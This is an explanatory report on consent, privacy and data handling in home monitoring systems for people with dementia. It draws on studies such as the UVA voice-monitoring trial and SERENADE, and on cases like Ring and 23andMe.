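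Gaugler and colleagues describe a fuller procedure for their 18-month trial of activity sensors. They gave each person with dementia a 30-point test of memory and thinking, the St. Louis University Mental Status examination. People who scored 20 or more gave written assent, and the rest gave verbal assent. Where applicable, a legally authorised representative also signed. In the homes with sensors, staff asked for verbal assent again every six months and removed the system if the person wanted it gone.

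A test score is a crude substitute for assessing capacity because it measures general ability. Someone who scores 19 may understand a door sensor, while someone who scores 23 may not understand what software can infer from a year of data. In this trial the score decided only how people gave their assent, so an error did little harm. Errors would matter much more if a team used a cut-off score to decide whom to ask.

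Because six months passed between visits, a woman who began to object a week after a visit depended on her caregiver to tell the staff, and the caregiver might have wanted to keep the system.

Consent also depends on an accurate explanation. The UVA team reassured caregivers during recruitment that it would not record their conversations and would focus on tone, intonation and loudness. But the system saved audio clips, and hired labellers listened to some of them. The consent process covered where the team would store data, so participants may have known more than this reassurance suggests. Still, many people would take "we will not record your conversation" to mean that no recording of their words would exist.

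### Who said no

Ko and colleagues tried to screen 201 caregivers between January 2021 and September 2023, but 82 never responded. Another 30 declined over privacy, 29 were not interested and 26 thought the study too burdensome, with some giving more than one reason. In 22 families, both the caregiver and the person with dementia agreed to take part, but only 11 of these pairs started.

About 31% of the 97 people who responded but did not consent gave privacy as a reason. Earlier in recruitment, Gao and colleagues had counted 68 people who did not join. Of these, 15 never replied and 17 cited privacy, or 32% of those who replied. The team credits its privacy measures with limiting such refusals to a quarter of the 68, but supporting that claim would require a comparison with families who had heard about the system without those measures. The share citing privacy among people who replied but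 did not join also barely changed by the end of recruitment, although the team had built a dashboard to show families what the system measured.

Ko and colleagues report that participants no longer had privacy concerns by the end of the study. Gao and colleagues surveyed the first six homes and found that five were satisfied. In the sixth, the man with dementia had unplugged the equipment because he suspected it was still listening. These families had already agreed to a microphone, so we can learn little from their answers about the 30 caregivers who refused one.

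All of these figures come from conversations with caregivers. The team doesn't report how many people with dementia objected, or how many caregivers declined because they expected an objection. It would help if future studies recorded the caregiver's answer and the answer of the person with dementia separately.

### When the proxy benefits from the system

A caregiver who gives proxy consent often has something to gain, such as better sleep or a return to work, while the system collects most of its data from the person with dementia. In the UVA study, the advice was for the caregiver. The person with dementia might benefit indirectly from a calmer household, but proxy consent still let caregivers agree to the monitoring of someone else to get a service for themselves.

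Caregivers can be good judges of what the person with dementia would want, because they usually know the person best. Their own needs also matter, since an exhausted caregiver may not be able to keep the person at home. But those needs can lead a caregiver to sincerely believe that the person wouldn't mind being monitored, even if they would.

Relatives can also misjudge how much an older person understands. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of people who received home-delivered meals and the relatives who supported them. Parents and adult children disagreed about when to use location tracking, sensors and web cameras. The children underestimated their parents' capacity to understand the technology, and most expected to involve them only minimally. Berridge (2024), a social work researcher at the University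 of Washington, writes that families who have to sort this out alone persuade or pressure the person, issue ultimatums, bypass them or hide the device.

The conflict can also lead a caregiver to refuse monitoring. A caregiver who often shouts, for example, has a reason to refuse a microphone, even if the person with dementia would be safer with one.

The usual safeguard is to ask the proxy what the person would choose, not whether the system would help. The answer is more reliable if it is based on something specific, such as how the person reacted when a neighbour installed a camera. A second relative who gains little from the system can answer separately, and if the two answers differ, the family at least knows it is guessing what the person would choose.

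English research rules only partly deal with the conflict of interest. The consultee can't be a paid care worker unless nobody closer is available and the worker has no connection with the project. But the usual consultee is an unpaid caregiver, who often hopes to benefit from the project, so the ethics committee and the researcher have to provide the independent check.

### Can safety justify overriding a refusal?

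Families who override a refusal often argue that the illness caused it. A man may be certain he never goes out at night because he doesn't remember doing it. Night-time departures from the Minder homes lasted for hours on average, long enough to be dangerous in winter. A door sensor is also less restrictive than a locked door or a move to a care home. If he used to say he wanted to stay at home whatever happened, respecting his refusal now could prevent what mattered most to him.

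Opponents of overriding a refusal can reply that it is not a symptom of dementia, since people without dementia also dislike being watched, and that the law allows anyone with capacity to take risks. Even without capacity, a person who believes someone is spying on them may be frightened every day, while the danger that monitoring is meant to detect may never arise. Most Minder households had no alert for a night-time departure in a whole year. There is also little evidence that monitoring prevents harm. The ATTILA trial, for example, did not show that extra equipment delayed moves into care.

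The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts about the household. Has the person already left the house at night? Could somebody reach them in time after an alert? Would a cheaper or less intrusive measure work, such as a light by the bathroom? The Mental Capacity Act has a similar test for restraint. A caregiver must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is.

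By that standard, if a man has walked out on two winter nights, his family has a good reason to put a sensor on the front door despite his objection, but not to add a microphone in the living room. A family that overrides a refusal should do it openly, because someone who doesn't know about a device can't object to it, and may never trust the family again after finding it.

A door sensor on its own is not restraint under the Act, since it neither uses force nor limits movement, but the caregiver's response to an alert may be. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives the example of Sarah, who stops Amir from leaving the house alone because of traffic. This might deprive him of his liberty. Except in some emergencies, the Act requires a court decision or formal authorisation before a caregiver can deprive someone of their liberty. A family planning to bring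 someone back indoors after every alert should get advice about the plan as well as the sensor.

### Visitors, care workers and recorded conversations

A microphone in a living room also picks up the voices of bystanders, who are rarely asked to agree. The UVA recruiters told caregivers that the team would analyse only speech from the caregiver and the person with dementia. But the software filters out other voices by discarding whole 5-second clips, so it may keep a visitor's words if the caregiver speaks in the same clip.

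The study offers little evidence about busy homes. Participating households had an average of 2.3 members, and one reason families did not take part was having other people in the home.

Paid care workers are in a harder position than visitors because the home is their workplace and they could lose their shifts if they refuse monitoring. Kadem and colleagues recommend that developers consider consent for caregivers as well as residents. A family can tell the agency about the sensors before it assigns anyone, so that workers can object before they depend on the job. The family can also explain the sensors again on the first day and offer to turn off the microphone during the worker's visits.

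In the United States, recording sound can also legally require bystanders' agreement. Federal wiretap law generally allows a private person to record a conversation if at least one participant has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A caregiver who is at work is not a participant when the aide and the person with dementia talk at home, so the caregiver's consent doesn't cover that conversation. The person with dementia may not have the capacity to consent. California and several other states require the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

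These laws apply less clearly to a system that measures only tone of voice. The federal law concerns the contents of a conversation, so a company could argue that loudness and pitch are not contents. That argument is much weaker if the system stores playable clips or uses a transcription service. The simplest precaution is to get written agreement from everyone who regularly spends time in the room, and to tell occasional visitors before they start talking. Door switches and motion sensors avoid the problem because they don't record sound.

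### Helping families decide early

*Let's Talk Tech* is a web-based decision aid that Berridge and colleagues developed for people with mild dementia and their caregivers. The two work through four technologies together, without a professional: location tracking, activity sensors, web cameras and companion robots that use AI and speech. For each one, they read what it does and its main risks and benefits, then discuss how they feel about it. The person with dementia records whether they would accept it, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. The tool also offers alternatives, so that refusing a device doesn't seem to mean refusing help.

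The conditions include being able to pause a device for privacy and getting reminders of what it collects. They are based on a survey of 825 adults, 201 of whom had memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory. At the end, the tool produces a summary that the pair can edit later.

Berridge and colleagues tested the tool with 33 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and their caregiver, and 29 pairs finished. More than 90% of participants thought the information was balanced. *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) found that caregivers afterwards understood the technologies better, knew more about their relatives' preferences and felt better prepared to make decisions. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

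Proxies may overestimate how well a relative understands a technology. *LET'S TALK TECH* (Berridge, 2024) found that after using the tool, caregivers believed their relatives understood all four technologies better, but the relatives' own understanding improved for only two. The sample of 29 may have been too small to detect modest gains, but caregivers may also have mistaken a pleasant conversation for comprehension. Asking the person to explain the device in their own words is a better check than relying on the caregiver's impression.

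All but one of the pairs in the pilot were couples, so it largely left out parents and adult children, the families in which the earlier study had found conflict. None of the four modules covers a microphone that listens for anger, although the companion robot raises some of the same questions. A University of Washington trial registry entry, *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, lists a further study of the tool as enrolling people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia.

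A record of the person's preferences is useful only if the right people see it. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 10 of 15 caregivers wanted to share the record with family and 8 with clinicians, and 30 of 32 clinicians wanted to receive their patients' reports. In England, *Quality statement 4* from NICE, the national body for health and care guidance, advises people who make best-interests decisions to use advance care plans. A preference report could become part of such a plan, as evidence of the person's wishes but not as advance consent. None of these studies followed families long enough to show whether caregivers kept to the recorded choices.

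### One household, from mild to severe dementia

In this invented example, Joan has Alzheimer's disease and lives in England with her husband, Peter. Their daughter, Claire, lives an hour away. While Joan still has capacity, she signs a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare that names Claire.

| Time | What changes | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, mild dementia | Peter suggests a door sensor, a sleep mat and a microphone | Joan, who can explain all three in her own words | She accepts the sensor and mat, refuses the microphone and writes down why |
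| Month 12, mild | The supplier offers an update that adds sound detection | Joan | She refuses, and Peter leaves the feature off |
| Month 24, moderate | Joan has gone out twice at night, and Peter wants her to wear a GPS watch | Joan cannot weigh the risks, even with pictures and a morning conversation, so Claire decides | Joan tries the watch, and Peter notes whether she takes it off |
| Month 30, moderate | A paid care worker starts visiting | The worker decides about her own data | Peter explains the sensors before her first shift |
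| Month 40, severe | Joan keeps pulling the mat off the bed | Claire, who treats this as dissent | Peter removes the mat, and the door sensor stays |
| Month 50, severe | Joan can no longer walk | Claire | The door sensor goes too |

The update in month 12 needs a new decision because Joan agreed to a switch on a door, and sound detection is a different kind of monitoring. If Peter asks for a microphone in month 40, Claire can use Joan's written reason to judge what Joan would say instead of guessing.

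Joan's loss of capacity to decide about the GPS watch in month 24 doesn't mean she has lost it for every decision. She may still understand the door sensor, so Peter should ask her about it separately. Once she no longer understands it, her original agreement is not enough, and Claire has to decide whether the sensor is still in Joan's best interests. If there were no power of attorney, Peter could make that decision as Joan's caregiver, but he should consult Claire because he benefits from the sensor too, by sleeping better.

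Claire isn't entirely neutral either, because an alert may spare her an anxious drive, so Joan's behaviour matters at month 40. If Joan pulls the mat away once, she may have been making the bed. But if she does it every night, or becomes upset when Peter puts it back, the family should take it as a refusal. Losing the mat's sleep data is a smaller harm than a nightly struggle.

The family should also ask Joan again when nothing obvious has changed. Gaugler and colleagues' six-month interval is a reasonable maximum, and a shorter one makes sense once Joan's condition starts to change quickly. Each time, Peter can show her the devices, explain them in a sentence and watch how she responds.

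If Joan had joined a research study at the start, her signature would not have been enough after she lost the capacity to consent to the study. To keep her enrolled, the team would have needed an ethics committee's approval and a consultee's advice. When she pulled at the mat, the team would have had to stop using it, whatever Peter or Claire thought. At home, no outsider will check, so Claire has to remember the door sensor in month 50 and remove it because it no longer helps Joan.

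## What does the system learn about the household, and who can use it?

A family that puts a motion sensor in the bathroom agrees to have movement recorded, but after a few months the record also shows how often people get up at night, how long they stay in the bathroom and when the house is empty. Software can use the record to estimate whether someone is ill. The company that runs the system usually holds this information, other firms may hold parts of it, and a son or daughter may look at it every day.

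### What ordinary readings reveal

Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, trained a model on 27,828 person-days of readings from the homes of 117 people with dementia. Bathroom visits, breathing rate at night and the number of earlier infections had the most influence on its predictions. For people outside the training data, the model had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 71%. It did about as well with readings from two or four days before the urine test, so someone with access to its output could suspect an infection before the caregiver knew of one, although at that level of accuracy the suspicion would often be wrong.

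Motion sensors can't tell residents apart. If a husband goes to the bathroom often because of a prostate problem, the system could flag his wife as ill, and his bathroom habits could end up in her medical notes.

The table lists what someone could work out from common sensors. Some entries are established uses, and others are simple deductions from a dated log.

| Sensor | What someone could infer |
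|---|---|
| Door contact | When the home is empty, how often people visit |
| Motion sensor | Trips to the toilet at night, a possible infection, rooms that nobody uses any more |
| Smart plug, cooker or water sensor | Cooking, bathing, how late someone watches television |
| Mat under the mattress | Snoring, pauses in breathing, nights spent elsewhere |
| Tags on household objects | Meals eaten, rubbish taken out |
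| Phone location | Home address, clinics, places of worship, friends |
| Ordinary camera | Identity, dress, behaviour, heart rate |
| Microphone | Words, moods, coughs, toilet flushes, visitors' conversations |

Heart rate is in the camera's row because Kadem and colleagues describe software that measures it from slight changes in skin colour. A camera that a family installs to detect falls may therefore also measure heart rate.

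Which activities count as private depends on what the data is for. *PrivateHub* (2026), a method for generating artificial sensor data, uses records of 11 activities from homes with motion, door, water and cooker sensors. It marks two of them, bathing and leaving home, as private, but leaving home is also the event that many dementia caregivers most want to know about.

Language models make it easier to draw conclusions from such records. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), researchers used a language model to draw conclusions about people from their phone data. Of these, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health, including guesses at diagnoses, medicines and doctors' names. The conclusions were sometimes wrong, but often more accurate and specific than the advertising industry's guesses. Some were about the user's family and friends.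 The study didn't use home sensors, but several newer monitoring systems already pass household logs to a language model, which could draw similar conclusions.

A person's voice may reveal personal information regardless of what they say. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice assistants, cites the view of many scientists that a voice can indicate someone's age, height, weight, race and possible illnesses, but gives no accuracy figure for this. Companies already advertise health detection. Sensi, which sells a system that listens in the home, publishes a relative's statement that it detected a father's urinary infection. A testimonial chosen by the seller is poor evidence that the detection is reliable, but it shows that the company treats household sound as health information.

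The system may also record information about the caregiver's health. The review *Sensor-based motion analysis for dementia detection* covers attempts to recognise dementia from how people move, including with the infrared motion sensors many homes already have. Someone with access to a couple's records could look for the same signs in the spouse who has no diagnosis and has never asked for a test.

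Coarser sensors limit both what anyone can infer and what the system can do. *An Intelligent and Privacy-Preserving Digital Twin Model for Aging-in-Place* (2025) describes a home system designed without cameras or microphones. Its temperature, light, noise and motion sensors were too coarse to identify activities in detail, so the designers added heat sensors with at most 32 × 32 points, which is enough to locate a person but far too few to recognise a face.

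The more private sensor sometimes works better too. *Non‐imaging Passive Infrared Matrix Bed Occupancy Sensor for Persons with Dementia* (Kumar, Qaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-resolution infrared sensor, mounted on the ceiling, to detect when someone gets out of bed. It replaces cameras, which work badly when the person is under heavy blankets, and pressure mats, which have to cover every position the person might sleep in.

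### Who receives the data

Data from a home monitoring system may reach more people than the family expects. *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health* (Bettini, Moradbeikie and Civitarese, 2025) traces where the data went in SERENADE, a project in Milan that looks for signs of dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment who live alone. The project had equipped 18 homes when the paper was written. Eight organisations or teams handled some of each patient's data, including a telemedicine team that stored it securely. The table shows what the others could see.

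| Who | What they can see | What the design keeps from them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Identity, medical records, results of the analysis | Nothing |
| University laboratory | All sensor readings, a floor plan, whether there are pets or regular visitors | Name and address |
| Installers | Name, address, telephone number, floor plan | Sensor readings |
| Technical monitors | Whether the equipment works, and some readings in passing | Name and address |
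| Makers of the watch, sleep sensor and toothbrush | Readings from their own devices, with a name and email address | Everything else |
| Google | The patient's movements outdoors, with a name and email address | Everything else |

The hospital gives each patient a code and each home an installation number. The laboratory receives readings under the code, while installers and technical monitors use the installation number to discuss faults. The hospital stores the link between the code and the patient's name securely, and the system logs who opened which data and when. As a result, installers can't read a patient's sleep record, and analysts don't know whose record they are reading.

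The protection is weakest where the project relies on consumer products. The device makers require a name and email address to register, so they can link readings to a person. Location is also hard to disguise, because the patient's daily movements start and end at home and the patient may be the only older person at that address. Bettini and colleagues therefore have a program on a protected server analyse the location data and pass on only results that don't include places, such as unusual changes in the time spent outside.

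A family that buys a system directly rarely has this separation. A single company may hold the name, address, payment details, sensor readings and alert history, and its staff may be able to see all of them together.

### Processing in the home or in the cloud

A system can analyse readings on a device in the home or send them to the company's computers, usually called the cloud. People Power Caregiver, which Levenson and colleagues tested, sends sensor data to AI software in the cloud. Kadem and colleagues describe cameras that analyse video on the device and never transmit it. Many systems mix the two approaches. The UVA voice system, for example, used a laptop in the home and stored audio in the cloud.

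Local processing leaves a company with less data to lose, sell or hand over to a court. But cloud processing lets the company run larger models, correct a fault without a visit and keep working data if the laptop breaks.

Analysing data at home still leaves some risk, because the results leave the house. A message that reads "anger detected, 18:40" is sensitive even if the audio no longer exists. The device in the home may also hold readings that others can see. Bettini and colleagues advise limiting how long it keeps them, because the technical monitors might see them. A relative with the laptop's password might also see them.

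The company can also change how it handles data after the sale. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings from going to its servers. A family that chooses a device for its local processing should find out whether an update can remove that feature.

Local processing does not necessarily make people feel less watched, either. Löbe and Petersen described to their interviewees an emotion-recognition camera that sent no pictures or sound to anyone, and most still objected to the constant observation.

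### What the UVA households were told

The UVA team thought carefully about privacy and even let households set the hours when the system ran. However, the team's account of what it told households conflicts with its account of what it did. The table compares statements from the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues and the recruitment paper by Ko and colleagues.

| What the team told households | What the team did, by its own account |
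|---|---|
| It would record only prosody, not the content of speech | It uploaded the raw sound files to the cloud, and had planned before deployment to save all of them |
| It would not record their conversations | It employed five labellers to listen to saved clips |
| It would not record the voices of unregistered speakers | It ran every clip through speech detection before checking who was speaking |
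| It had no files with transcripts of their conversations | It detected speech with a Google service that turns speech into text |

Some of these statements are compatible. The laptop could have discarded Google's text at once, leaving no transcript files. The detectors did work from prosody, and the team may have been thinking of the analysis when it promised not to record the content of speech. But a 5-second sound file contains whatever words people spoke in that time, so the promise was untrue in its ordinary sense.

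The stored sound also went beyond arguments, because the clips that the labellers checked included some that the detectors had not flagged.

In these two papers, the team doesn't explain several things a household would want to know:

- whether the labellers' work was described to participants before they signed
- whether the speech-detection step sent sound to Google's computers, and whether Google kept any of it
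- what happened to clips of visitors after the software had rejected them
- who ran the cloud storage, who could open the files and when the team would delete them

The question about Google matters most for bystanders. Google normally runs its speech recognition on its own computers. If the UVA system used it that way, a visitor's words would have left the house before the software checked whether to ignore them.

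An ethics board had approved the labellers, but a caregiver who remembered only the recruiter's reassurance would have had no reason to ask who might listen.

### Checking accuracy without keeping every conversation

The team had a good reason to keep the sound. Gao and colleagues write that they could investigate disagreements between caregivers and detectors only because they had saved the recordings. If the team had kept its promise strictly, the families would have had more privacy, but nobody would have discovered how poorly the conflict detector performed in some homes.

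However, testing doesn't require all the audio. The labellers judged emotion in 1,186 clips from the six homes, about 99 minutes in total. A single home with four hours of conversation a day would produce 480 hours in four months.

A better approach is to decide in advance which clips to keep. The software could save a random one in ten of the clips it flags and one in fifty of the others, and delete the rest immediately. In the invented home used earlier, where 1% of clips contain conflict, this would leave about 12 hours of sound instead of 480. The sample would still give a rough estimate of how much conflict the detector missed, good enough to tell a useful detector from a poor one. If the detector missed a tenth of the conflict clips, about 7 of the missed clips would turn up in the four-month sample, compared with about 35 if it missed half.

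Developers have other ways to reduce the exposure, each with a cost.

- They can save sound for only two weeks, with fresh consent from everyone in the home, and delete it after labelling. They would miss problems that start later, such as a change in someone's voice, unless they repeated the test.
- They can let the household listen first and remove clips. People would probably remove their worst arguments, which are the clips the test most needs. The caregiver would also be deciding what remained of the other person's speech.
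- They can filter the sound so that listeners hear the melody of speech but can't make out the words. Labellers would then lose evidence, since the same angry tone can accompany a threat or a complaint about the football.
- They can play acted recordings through a loudspeaker on the sofa and see what the detector does. This needs no private speech and would have exposed a badly placed microphone, but it doesn't test the caregiver's own voice.

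Artificial data like *PrivateHub*'s can help developers build a detector without sharing real households' records, but it can't show whether the detector works in a particular kitchen.

Families can also ask what data a "prosody only" system keeps. A single loudness figure for each clip contains no words, but software may be able to rebuild intelligible speech from a very detailed acoustic record, even without the original audio.

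### Showing people their data

The UVA team tried to reassure households by showing them what it collected. Its dashboard displayed how often the system had detected each mood, how caregivers rated their own emotions, and how many tips they had followed and found helpful. It showed none of the household's words or conversations. Ko and colleagues credit the dashboard with easing concerns about privacy.

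The team gave a more specific answer to the man with dementia who had unplugged the equipment. They showed the couple graphs of loudness and the times of the stored samples, which all fell within the system's set hours. They also showed them that there were no transcript files.

The list of times was good evidence because it addressed his fear that the system was listening when it should have been off, although he had to trust that the list was complete. The graphs were weaker evidence because they showed only loudness, while the sound files they were made from contained words. Someone who saw only the dashboard could reasonably conclude that the system held nothing else.

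A more honest demonstration would start with the most sensitive item, the stored audio. The developer could play the couple one of their own clips, tell them who else may hear it, and delete it in front of them. An access log like SERENADE's would then let them check who had opened their files. Some people would withdraw after hearing the clip, but those who stayed would know what they had agreed to.

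The dashboard also reveals private information. A daily count of angry moments contains no words, but a caregiver may mind her sister seeing it more than she would mind her sister overhearing a conversation about lunch.

### Leaks, snooping and company sales

Several well-known companies have failed to protect recordings from people's homes. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the camera company Ring of giving every employee and hundreds of contractors access to customers' videos. The FTC alleged that one employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, and that hackers broke into about 55,000 American customers' accounts. Some hackers allegedly used the cameras' speakers to threaten and insult people, including elderly people. Ring, which Amazon owns, denied breaking the law and agreed to pay $5.8 million.

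In February 2024 the camera company Wyze told customers that about 13,000 of them had received images from other people's cameras after an outage, and that 1,504 had tapped on the images. The company blamed a software component that had mixed up users and devices, and no attacker was involved.

Voice assistants have had similar problems. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who reviewed them. In 153 of them, the device had started recording although nobody had said the wake phrase. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. A family that asks a monitoring company to delete a recording should also ask whether it will delete the related transcripts, summaries and alerts.

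None of these cases involved a dementia monitoring system, but such systems use the same components: cameras or microphones, a cloud account and staff who investigate faults. The attacks on Ring accounts relied largely on weak or reused passwords. Relatives who share one login make this worse, because nobody can tell who has looked at what. Families can reduce this risk by using separate accounts with a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, but this does not prevent misuse by the company's own staff.

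The company may also be sold. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data from about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale. Many US states objected, and the data went to a non-profit organisation led by the company's co-founder. Customers could ask the company to delete their data, but they had no vote on the buyer.

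A person with dementia may not remember that the company has their data, and an emailed notice of such a sale may go to a caregiver who stopped using the product two years earlier. Research projects have a similar problem when they end. In the two UVA papers, the team doesn't explain what happened to the stored sound after the study, and the project has since closed.

### Control within the family

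Access by relatives matters as well as access by outsiders. A relative can use the data every day, and the person with dementia can't easily avoid that relative's reaction.

KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* describes a woman who stopped falling asleep in her recliner because the monitoring technology would send her family a false alert. Nobody had told her to stop, and her family may never have known that she did. The article also describes a daughter who watched her father's activity on an app until she realised that it was showing his dog.

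The people Löbe and Petersen interviewed expected this kind of pressure. A man with dementia thought that someone who wore a GPS bracelet and kept walking to a lake after being told not to "will certainly be reproached afterwards". Other interviewees feared that people would lose trust in a caregiver who monitored them, or would hide their feelings if a camera reported every sign of a bad mood. One caregiver said anger was part of life, and compared stepping in at the first sign of it to giving someone drugs to keep them cheerful.

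Another caregiver welcomed the idea. A ten-minute aggressive argument affected her long after it ended, and she saw no reason to go through one if a device could warn her. Both views are reasonable, because a caregiver can respond to an early warning by leaving the person alone for a while or by suppressing every complaint. The caregiver's response matters more than the warning's accuracy.

People with dementia in the study generally valued privacy highly, and some said they would accept less safety to keep it. Some caregivers were willing to limit the privacy of the person they cared for to improve safety. Participants were describing what they expected rather than what they had experienced, but the case of the woman with the recliner suggests that at least some of the fears are realistic.

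Relatives who live far away depend more on the data because they see little else. In an account that Rowlands summarises, the journalist Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi's device, which picks up coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum asks for his father's consent, but the article questions whether someone of that age can fully understand what he is agreeing to.

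Relatives may have good reason to know more than the older person chooses to tell them. *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a former Microsoft executive who built a camera-free monitoring product after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. People hide falls for many reasons, including fear of losing their home, and hiding them can be dangerous. But someone who hides a fall because she fears a care home may also start to hide her movements from the sensor.

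Families can reduce the conflict by limiting who sees what. A son abroad may need to know that his father hasn't left the bedroom by noon, but he doesn't need a minute-by-minute log. A caregiver's mood data can stay with the caregiver, as the UVA tips did. The family can also agree on what relatives won't do with the information, such as question someone about each trip to the kitchen. Letting the person with dementia see the same screen as everyone else makes it harder for relatives to use the data secretly.

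### Watching paid care workers

A system installed for the person with dementia also records the worker's day. A door sensor shows that she arrived at 8:20 instead of 8:00, and a microphone picks up her phone call to her own child. One caregiver in the German interviews pointed out that people who know they are being watched may change how they provide care.

A 2016 US law already requires electronic verification of the personal care visits that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for. The record includes the worker, the client, the service, the place and the start and end times. Home sensors can add information about what happened during the visit, but it is often misleading. An hour without movement in the living room could mean that a worker neglected her client or that she sat with him while he slept.

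The record can protect workers too. If a client with dementia accuses a worker of stealing or of never turning up, a door log may show that she was there, or that she was absent on the day the money went missing. For this to work, she needs access to the record, not just the family or her agency. A fair agreement would also rule out disciplining workers based on a detector's output alone, since the detectors make too many mistakes.

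### Recordings of anger and abuse

A system that detects a caregiver's anger towards a person with dementia will sometimes record abuse, because verbal abuse by family caregivers is common. *Abuse of people with dementia by family carers* (Cooper, Selwood and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 220 caregivers in England. About half reported some abusive behaviour in the previous three months, and a third reported a level the researchers considered important. Most of the abuse was verbal, and three caregivers reported occasional physical abuse.

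Recordings can protect people who can't report what happened to them. In 2011 Jane Worroll, whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, hid a camera in her mother's room at a London care home. It filmed a care worker hitting her mother, and the worker went to prison.

However, a system like UVA's is badly designed for this purpose. It gives its advice to the caregiver, who also controls the equipment, so it would suggest a breathing exercise to an abusive caregiver without offering the person with dementia anything. Rough handling and neglect can also make no sound.

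Detectors that label clips as "angry" are not good evidence, because a caregiver who shouts "Stop!" as her husband reaches for a hot pan may sound as angry as one who is threatening him. A count of "angry" clips could do real damage in a dispute between siblings over who should look after their mother, even if nobody has listened to the clips. Anyone who relies on such a record should hear the audio, including what came before and after each clip, but a system that keeps only isolated clips can't provide that context.

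Recordings in a company's cloud can also reach a court. After a man died at a house in Arkansas in 2015, prosecutors demanded the recordings from the suspect's Echo speaker. Amazon resisted at first and handed them over in 2017, after the suspect agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The possibility of such use could discourage the caregivers who most need help. Someone ashamed of shouting may accept a private prompt to take a break, but not a recording that a social worker might hear. But a promise of complete secrecy would leave the person with dementia unprotected, and a developer may be unable to keep it. Most US states require certain professionals to report suspected abuse of vulnerable adults, and those professionals may include the researchers or nurses who hear the clips.

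The UVA team doesn't explain in either paper what labellers were supposed to do if they heard abuse. Before the first recording, developers need to decide who reviews a worrying clip, how quickly, and what would lead them to call the authorities. They also have to tell both the caregiver and the person with dementia, in plain words, that help with anger is confidential only up to that point.

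## Who can switch the system off, and what happens while it is off?

Turning a monitoring system off is the simplest way to limit what it collects, but the system then misses the events the family installed it to catch. A short gap usually does little harm if the caregiver knows about it. The danger is that a caregiver who doesn't know will go to work or to bed and assume that no alerts means nothing is wrong.

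Monitoring can stop in at least seven ways.

| How monitoring stops | Who knows at the time | What the caregiver may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled hours | Whoever set them | An argument at five in the morning will still produce a message |
| A deliberate pause | Whoever paused it | Relatives who live elsewhere know about it |
| A pause nobody ends | Nobody | The system resumed when the visitor left |
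| Someone unplugs it | That person, who may forget | The equipment is still plugged in |
| A fault | The company, if it checks | No alerts means no problems |
| A power or internet failure | People at home notice a power cut, but may not notice lost internet | Everything restarts when the lights come back |
| The company ends the service | The company, and customers who read its notice | A device with a light on still works |

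Phone alerts can also stop while the sensors keep running. One man in the trial by Gaugler and colleagues got so many calls at first that he set the system to email him instead of phoning between midnight and six. "I needed my sleep too," he said, and he liked the system better afterwards. But an email would not have woken him if his relative had left the house at two in the morning.

### Pausing and forgetting to resume

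Households could turn the UVA voice system off when a visitor came. Gao and colleagues warn that a caregiver may then forget to turn it back on, but they don't report how often this happened. This is easy to forget, since the caregiver may be busy with dishes and a tired, unsettled relative after the visitor leaves, and nothing in the room shows that the system is still off.

Someone who has stopped noticing the microphone will probably not notice that it is off. One husband told Ko and colleagues that constant recording felt strange at first, but that after two or three weeks "you just forget about it."

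Forgetting to end a pause can leave the system off for much longer than planned. In a hypothetical week, a caregiver pauses it four times for three hours each, or 12 hours in total. Each pause has a one-in-five chance of lasting another 48 hours because nobody ends it. On average, forgetting adds 4 × 1/5 × 48 = 38.4 hours, so the system is off for 50.4 of the week's 168 hours.

| What happens after each pause | Average hours off per week | Share of the week |
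|---|---|---|
| The caregiver always resumes on time | 12.0 | 7% |
| One pause in five lasts 48 hours too long | 50.4 | 30% |
| A reminder ends each forgotten pause after 3 extra hours | 14.4 | 9% |
| The reminder works only half the time | 32.4 | 19% |

These figures assume that the gaps don't overlap. The time off also varies widely from week to week. In about 41% of weeks the caregiver never forgets to turn the system back on after a pause, and it is off for 7% of the time. Forgetting once raises that to 36%. If the detector catches 90% of events while it is running, and events are equally likely at any hour, it would catch 63% of all events with the forgotten pauses and 82% with a reminder that always works.

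A reminder on the caregiver's phone that monitoring is paused won't always work, because the phone may be in another room. The device could also chime in the room where it is paused, but an unexplained chime may upset someone with dementia. The caregiver could instead choose the length of the pause at the start, but guests often stay longer than expected.

### A switch that people can trust

The man with dementia who feared that the UVA equipment was still listening unplugged it more than once, and monitoring stopped for a time when the laptop ran out of power. The team showed him timestamps and loudness graphs, but these covered only what the system had already done. He also needed a way to tell whether it was listening at that moment, and pulling the plug was something he could see and do himself.

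Even then, he couldn't be sure the microphone was off. A laptop normally switches to its battery when unplugged, so the microphone may have kept working for hours. A physical switch that cuts the microphone's power, with a light on the same circuit, would have been quicker and easier to check. The switch doesn't depend on software, so a bug or an update can't turn the microphone back on.

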